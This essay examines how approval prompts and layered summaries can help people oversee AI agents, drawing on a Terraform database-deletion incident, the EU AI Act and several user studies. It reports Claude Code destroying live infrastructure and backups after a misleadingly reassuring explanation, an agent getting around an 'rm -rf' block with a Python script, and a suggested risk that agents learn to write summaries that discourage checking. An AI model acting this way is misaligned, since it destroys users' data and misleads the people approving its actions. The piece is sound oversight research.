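Engineers who manage servers and databases often use Terraform, a program that builds infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it has already built in a state file. When an engineer runs `terraform plan`, Terraform compares the description with the state file and the real infrastructure, and lists the changes it would make. A plus sign means create, a minus sign means destroy, and a tilde means change in place. `-/+` means Terraform would destroy something and build a replacement.

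Suppose an engineer edits a description to add some servers and turn on encryption for an existing database. Amazon's cloud can't encrypt that database in place, so the preview includes these lines:

```
# aws_db_instance.main must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
```

The engineer wanted to make the data safer, but Terraform will delete the database and create an empty one. The preview shows this, but if the plan affects 46 resources and each takes up 20 lines, the deletion is somewhere in about 900 lines, next to a setting that has changed from false to true as the engineer intended.

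Terraform ends the preview with a total, such as "34 to add, 12 to change, 1 to destroy". The total shows that something will be destroyed, but it doesn't name the database. An engineer who often replaces old servers may be used to seeing "1 to destroy". A first line that read "Deletes the customer database and creates an empty one" would be much harder to miss, and the full list could follow.

A preview can also match the state file but not what the user has in mind. This contributed to an accident on 26 February 2026, when Claude Code deleted the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, teaches Terraform. He describes what he saw at each stage in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata.

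Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform to set up a second website, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create all of it again. Grigorev noticed a long list of new resources and stopped the agent. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the plan had about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. Terraform had already created some of them by the time he intervened, because he had turned off the permission prompts.

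He then asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. In the interview, he says he also told it to leave the live system alone and to show him a list first. While the agent worked, he copied his old Terraform files to the new computer. He didn't notice the agent unpack them and replace the current state file with the old one, which described the live system.

The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It explained that Terraform had created the resources, so removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this was logical. In his first account he says he didn't stop the command, but in the interview he remembers agreeing to it. Neither account mentions a list of what the command would destroy. His timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's own request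 for confirmation.

The command deleted the network, the load balancers and the database, where one table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. It also deleted the automatic backups, which Grigorev had expected to survive. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

This is one incident, and Grigorev reconstructed it afterwards. Still, on the same evening, the same expert caught the problem that appeared as an unexpectedly long list and missed the one that came with a sensible reason. That reason was true of the duplicates, but it didn't mention that the target was now the live system or that the backups would be deleted too. A line such as "Destroys the live course database and its backups" would have directly contradicted his instructions.

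A complete list of resources might have saved the database, but only if Grigorev had read it, and it might not have mentioned the backups. He now reviews every Terraform plan himself and runs every destructive command by hand. He has also turned on deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, so he no longer depends entirely on noticing the right line.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

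The EU's AI Act takes a broader approach than the payment rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight, which covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
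- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it doesn't specify which facts a screen must show. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

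Making people aware that they may rely too much on a system is probably the easiest of these duties to satisfy and the least useful by itself. Virk and Liu's participants missed serious flaws despite such a warning. Article 14 leaves the company to choose which facts its overseers need to interpret output correctly.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and the original start date was 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that edits a small company's website would probably not be high-risk in either category.

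### Can the list be fixed in advance?

Payment law can specify two facts because millions of payments have the same form. Research studies differ more, so the consent rule sets a standard and lets researchers choose the facts. Agents' tasks can differ even more. One agent might send a letter, change a firewall and delete a folder in the same hour, and no short list of facts would suit all three actions.

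A reasonable reply is that designers can make a separate list for each type of action:

| Type of action | Facts to show every time |
|---|---|
| Send | Recipients, contents, and where the contents came from |
| Delete | What and how many, whether it is live, and whether a backup will survive |
| Pay | Amount, payee and what the payment is for |
| Grant access | Who gets it, to what, and until when |

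This would solve a good part of the problem. With the "delete" list, the hospital manager would have seen that the query affected 1,550 appointments, and Grigorev would have seen that he was about to lose the live database and its backups. Kodathala and colleagues' results with cards filled in from the tool call also support the idea.

But the software first has to identify the type of action, and Yan's system often mislabelled part of what a tool could do. Classifying each call instead of the tool helps, but the type of some calls is hard to recognise. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev repeats a story from Twitter in which someone blocked a coding agent from using `rm -rf`, and the agent wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. If the software classed this as "run a script", the approval prompt would show the wrong facts.

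A fixed list can also miss what is unusual about a particular case, such as the real patients among the hospital's appointments. Each list needs a spare line for anything surprising, such as a departure from the request. A person or a model has to decide what goes there. The drug alerts suggest that the line should usually be empty, because people will learn to skip it if every prompt has a warning.

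Designers can also make the actions more standard. A payment needs only a short list because a payment instruction can only pay, whereas an agent with a general command line can do almost anything the computer allows. The letting agency could give its agent a tool that only sends one approved letter to the tenants of one building, so the manager would need to check only the building, the increase and the date. A developer who wants an agent to find and repair whatever is broken can't narrow the tools that far, because nobody knows in advance what the repair will involve.

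## Detail on demand

Most details of an action aren't essential, but an approver may still want some of them. A manager who reads that a query will delete 1,550 appointments may want to look at a few, and a programmer may want to read the query. Detail on demand shows both of them a short view first and lets them open the evidence behind each statement. The phrase comes from research on data displays. In 1996, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised designers to give people an overview first, then let them zoom and filter, and supply details on demand.

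Neither a short summary that can't be expanded nor a full log with a search box counts as detail on demand. A task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* illustrates the difference. An agent had to calculate how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. It often couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate.

| Design | What the user sees first | How the user could discover the estimate |
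|---|---|---|
| Short summary | The saving | They can't |
| Full log with a search box | Every page, click and comment | By searching for the youth price, if they think of it |
| Detail on demand | The saving, and "Youth price: estimated, not found" | By reading the first view, then opening the pages where the agent looked |

The search box helps only people who already suspect that a price is missing. With detail on demand, users also need some suspicion before they decide to click, but the first view can give them a reason for it.

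### Three studies of finished tasks

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web. Its screen shows the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the pages.

The researchers first watched participants use this screen to run three tasks at once, as a busy user might. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten lists of tuna recipes and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the youth price, and only three of those six users noticed. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

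Participants found the record long, repetitive, and hard to return to after doing something else. Reading it didn't always help. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The record listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people to use them to judge finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as linked boxes. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text whose underlined phrases opened screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The full record remained available with all three.

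| Summary | Wrong results spotted | Correct results accepted | Average time on a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

The specification did best and the flowchart worst, but they differed by only six answers out of 23. Each summary was also used for different tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to spot. People who used the specification took the longest and opened the full record eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. Part of its advantage may have come from this extra checking.

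For the last study, the researchers combined the best features into one screen. It showed each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unclear, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with this screen and four with the ordinary record. Half of the agent's results were wrong.

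| | Ordinary record | Linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when they spotted a wrong result | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence in correct results they accepted (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong results they accepted (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that people missed the same number of wrong results with either screen, 11 of 24, and that the slightly higher accuracy came from two correct results that users of the ordinary record rejected.

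The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, people felt less sure about the wrong results they accepted than about the correct ones, so doubt was a useful signal to look again. With the linked specification, they felt about equally sure of both. But the sample is tiny. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence in missed errors runs from almost nothing to a very large effect, and the interval for the time saved on spotted errors includes zero.

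These participants had about five minutes to judge each finished answer, whereas an approver judges an action before it happens, often in seconds. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the screens.

### Why a reasonable process reassures people

In the comparison of summaries, people who wrongly accepted a result most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". The researchers propose that an outline of the process hides mistakes in carrying it out. If an agent opens the right website and finds the price list but reads the wrong line, its flowchart is the same as if it had read the right one. A user who checks the flowchart will find no mistake and may conclude that the answer is correct.

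A requirement directs the user's attention to the result instead. "Price is for a five-year-old" is either true or false, however sensible the agent's search was. A stated assumption also identifies a choice that the agent made and the user might have made differently. For example, a family can correct a wrong assumption about where they live, which the agent can't tell on its own. Virk and Liu's participants were poor at noticing what an analysis had left out, and stating an assumption gives readers something specific to disagree with, so they don't have to notice the omission themselves.

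Participants liked the assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Another preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had failed to find, while the other summaries made the agent look confident. But some people felt lost without the order of events. One called the context "very torn apart" and went back to the full record to understand what had happened.

The linked screen was meant to give people both, and those who accepted a wrong answer cited a reasonable process less often when they used it. But a tidy list of requirements can also be reassuring. One participant accepted results because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. The researchers suspect the green ticks added to the false confidence. They based the ticks on the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have applied a filter, that requirement still got a tick.

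### Speed, comprehension and error detection

Other experiments have also found that linked evidence saves time. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) began by examining 96 runs of web agents. The average run had 12 steps, but only about three of them mattered for checking the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and other routine actions.

Their system uses a language model to pick out the web pages that the answer is based on. It then reopens them as the agent left them, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one case, a user asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, and the agent searched in Highland Park. The highlighted location lets the user see the mistake and correct it on the page without starting again.

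Fourteen people checked eight answers each, half with HANSEL and half with a screen that showed the answer and links to its sources. Both screens included the full record of steps. On tasks they got right, participants took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the right answer in 19 cases (68%) with HANSEL and 17 (61%) without, a difference that could easily be chance. This measure is strict, since participants had to correct the error as well as notice it. Average confidence rose from 4.82 without HANSEL to 6.05 with it on a seven-point scale, much more than accuracy did. Zhang and colleagues saw some participants check that the agent had taken the expected steps and then accept the answer without asking whether it had taken them correctly.

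In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a screen for following long runs, with separate tabs for the agent's activity, a timeline, its commands and technical messages. Eight people answered questions about two runs, such as which files the agent had produced. With the new screen, they took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% on an existing dashboard. One person's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The quiz also gave hints about where to look, which a real approver wouldn't have.

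| Study | People | Speed | Comprehension | Detecting the agent's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, linked screen | 12 | 41 s faster when spotting a wrong result | Not measured | No improvement |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 | 37 s faster on correct answers | Self-ratings only | 68% against 61%, possibly chance |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 55 s faster per question | 93% against 80% | Not measured |

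None of these studies shows that people catch more errors when they can open the evidence. Saving time could still make approvals safer if it led people to check more often.

### When opening the detail is worth it

Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, as the approver sees it after reading the summary. Let *r* be the chance that the detail reveals the harm, if there is any, clearly enough for the approver to refuse. *L* is the loss that a refusal avoids, and *c* is the cost of reading. Opening the detail is worth it if

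*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one action in 200 is harmful, and a harmful action takes 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to repair. The detail takes one minute to read and reveals the harm half the time. Opening it saves an average of 0.005 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 3 minutes of repair work per action, so it is worth the minute of reading.

But the approver has to guess *p*, mostly from the summary. If the summary looks fine, they might put the chance of harm at one in 2,000. Opening the detail then seems to be worth only 0.3 minutes, so they leave it closed. Several participants who used the ordinary Magentic-UI screen checked the record only when something in the answer looked wrong. In HANSEL's experiment, people went straight from the answer to the evidence in 54 of 56 reviews, but their task was to check answers, while an approver at work is usually trying to get something else done.

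Leaving the detail closed may be perfectly sensible. It depends on how reliably the summary warns about harmful actions. Compare two invented summaries, which both also put a warning on 5% of harmless actions:

| | Warns about 9 in 10 harmful actions | Warns about 1 in 5 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm when there is no warning | 0.05% | 0.42% |
| Value of opening the detail | 0.3 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
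| Chance of harm when there is a warning | 8.3% | 2.0% |
| Value of opening the detail | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |

An approver who sees no warning is right to move on if they have the better summary, but with the worse one they should open the detail every time, because the lack of a warning is almost no evidence that the action is safe. The two screens look identical when there is no warning, so the approver can't tell which kind of summary they have unless somebody has measured how often it misses harm.

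If links to the evidence cut the reading time from 60 seconds to 15, the detail is worth opening whenever the chance of harm is above one in 2,400, instead of one in 600. The approver who guessed one in 2,000 should then open it. But if the screen also makes people more confident that the action is safe, it lowers their estimate of the chance of harm (*p*) as well as the reading time (*c*), and they may open the detail no more often than before.

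*r* depends on what the click reveals. For the hospital manager, the query has an *r* close to zero, because they can't tell that a date condition is missing. A list of the appointments would have a much higher *r*, because the manager would recognise real patients. So an "advanced" button that reveals only the command is little use to the person who most needs help.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how *p* might become even less reliable. If companies train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, since tired people approve those readily. The agents would then learn to keep the detail closed without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

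### Rules for a layered prompt

The evidence suggests four rules for a prompt with detail behind it: keep essential facts in view, link every claim to its evidence, show gaps as gaps, and open unusual steps by default. For the hospital query, they might produce this:

| Always in view | Opens on a click |
|---|---|
| Deletes 1,550 appointments; the last clean-up deleted 35 | The appointments, newest first (already open) |
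| Texts a cancellation to 1,310 patients | The message and the recipients |
| Backup: not checked | The backup settings |
| Agent's reason: remove duplicate test appointments | The user's request and the query |

**Essential facts belong in the first view.** If one approver in ten opens the detail, the other nine miss any fact that appears only there. Designers can check a design for this problem without recruiting anyone, by changing one essential fact to a plausible wrong value, such as 1,550 appointments instead of 240, and seeing whether the first view changes. If it doesn't, the first view is missing that fact and should include it.

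Claude Code applies a version of this rule to standing permissions. According to Anthropic, it offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. But a pattern such as `npm test *` has the same weakness as the rule for `python`, because the command runs whatever the project's files define as tests.

**Every claim should link to its evidence.** The evidence should be something that would look different if the claim were false. A picture of the basket meets this test, but the log entry for the pizza order doesn't, because it listed three items when the basket held two. The interface that Hossain and colleagues tested with 80 people linked a statement of the combined effect to the events behind it.

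Even good evidence can be incomplete or wrong in places. HANSEL found 86% of the pages that mattered, and about one in six of its highlights was invalid. Some were invalid because the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. People may not notice such faults, because evidence reassures them even before they read it. In the comparison of summaries, one participant accepted a wrong answer while noting that all the relevant information was there.

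**The interface should show when evidence is missing.** A designer can test this by removing a piece of evidence and checking what happens to the claim it supported. The claim should change to "not checked" or "not found". If it stays the same or disappears, the approver won't know that anything is missing. HANSEL makes one kind of gap obvious. An agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia answered from its own knowledge without looking anything up, so there would be no evidence pages to show.

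A list of gaps can be incomplete. The hospital prompt shows "Backup: not checked" only because somebody thought to add a line for backups. Two participants who used the linked specification became suspicious when it listed few or no assumptions, and several wondered whether the agent had missed better sources. Participants could check the facts it had found, but not whether it had searched widely enough.

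**Open unusual steps by default.** This rule deals directly with the problem of *p*, because the approver no longer has to suspect anything before they see the detail. The studies of layered screens didn't test it, but the invented numbers give an idea of when it would work. Out of 1,000 actions, five are harmful, and opening the detail stops half of the harmful ones that it covers:

| Details that open by default | Harmful actions stopped | Reading time | Net saving |
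|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the approver opens none | 0 | 0 min | 0 min |
| All | 2.5 | 1,000 min | 2,000 min |
| Those flagged by the better summary | 2.25 | 54 min | 2,646 min |
| Those flagged by the worse summary | 0.5 | 51 min | 549 min |

Opening only the flagged details saves the most if the software is good at recognising harmful actions. If it isn't, opening everything does better in the calculation, but only because of the assumption that people will read the thousandth detail as carefully as the first, which the drug alerts suggest they won't.

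Software also needs a sensible definition of "unusual". At the hospital, it would have to check the size of the effect, because this clean-up was more than 40 times larger than the last one.

### Explanations on request

Until version 2.1.257, Claude Code users could press Ctrl+E on the permission prompt for a shell command to see an explanation written by a model, according to Anthropic's documentation. The change came between late August 2026, when version 2.1.246 was current, and mid-November, when 2.1.322 was, judging by the version numbers in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026).

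The prompt that Anthropic now documents shows a one-line description above the command. In the example, "Run the test suite" appears above `npm test`. The keys listed at the bottom are Esc to cancel and Tab to amend, and none is for an explanation. Every user therefore gets a short description, and those who want a longer one have to ask the agent.

Claude Code users can ask about a command by attaching a comment to their answer when they are asked to approve it. If the user selects "No" and types "What would this delete?", Claude Code sends the question to the agent as the reason for the refusal, and the agent carries on working. If the user selects "Yes" and types the same question, Claude Code runs the command before passing on the question.

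Some users of other products want an explanation key. On the forum for Cursor, another coding tool, one user posted a request titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. The user wants the explanation to cover what each part of the command does, the order in which the parts run, the agent's reason for running it, and what success or failure would look like. The user also wants it to highlight risky patterns such as recursive deletion, and suggests an option to explain every command in a session.

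That option would matter because a key helps only people who already know that they don't understand a command. It doesn't help someone who thinks they understand `make clean` but doesn't know what the project's Makefile will delete. An explanation based only on the command wouldn't help them either.

Claude Code can also point out a problem without being asked. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes "You should know" notes, for which a second agent periodically rereads the conversation and looks for one thing the user may have missed, such as a compromise the main agent made without mentioning it or a result that looks wrong. The user sees a short note and can select "Learn more" for an explanation.

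This is close to opening unusual steps by default, and the second agent isn't reviewing its own work. But it can't read files or run commands, so it can use only what is already in the conversation. The notes are separate from the permission prompts and off by default. Each check counts towards the user's costs or usage limits.

### Making approvers give their reasons

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better explanations will be enough. They argue that people rarely engage with every detail, that explanations can be wrong, and that relying on agents weakens the skills people need to judge them. They propose that the software should sometimes make approvers think before they can continue.

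One method is pre-commitment, in which approvers record their own view before they see what the agent recommends, so the recommendation shouldn't become the starting point for their judgement. Another is to ask approvers a question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" An approver who has to answer can't leave all the detail closed and click "allow" by reflex.

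Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these methods on people approving agents' actions. They rely partly on a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reports that forcing people to engage can reduce over-reliance on AI when making decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also take from it a warning that people may dislike designs that do this. Users who dislike the questions enough will turn them off, as many have already done with permission prompts.

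Answering the questions would also take 33 minutes a day for an approver who handles 100 prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each answer. People would probably soon learn to type "looks fine", and their reviews would then look careful in the record even when they weren't. Asking only about the 5% of actions that software flags would take less than two minutes a day, but the software would again have to recognise which actions deserve a question.

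Mitchell and colleagues suggest detecting approvers who have stopped paying attention by recording whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They reason that a reviewer who no longer asks questions has probably stopped reviewing. That may be true, but not asking is also sensible if the summary reliably warns about harm. Planting known errors, which they also suggest, would distinguish the two cases better, because an attentive approver with a good summary would still catch them.

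Forced engagement and detail on demand can work together. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and Zhang and colleagues both suggest adding some form of forced engagement to their own screens. It seems most promising when the question has a short answer that software can check. Before showing the effect of the hospital query, the software could display the question, "About how many appointments should this delete?" If the manager types 240, the software can show that figure beside 1,550. A manager who doesn't know can leave the answer blank, and the software can open the list of appointments.
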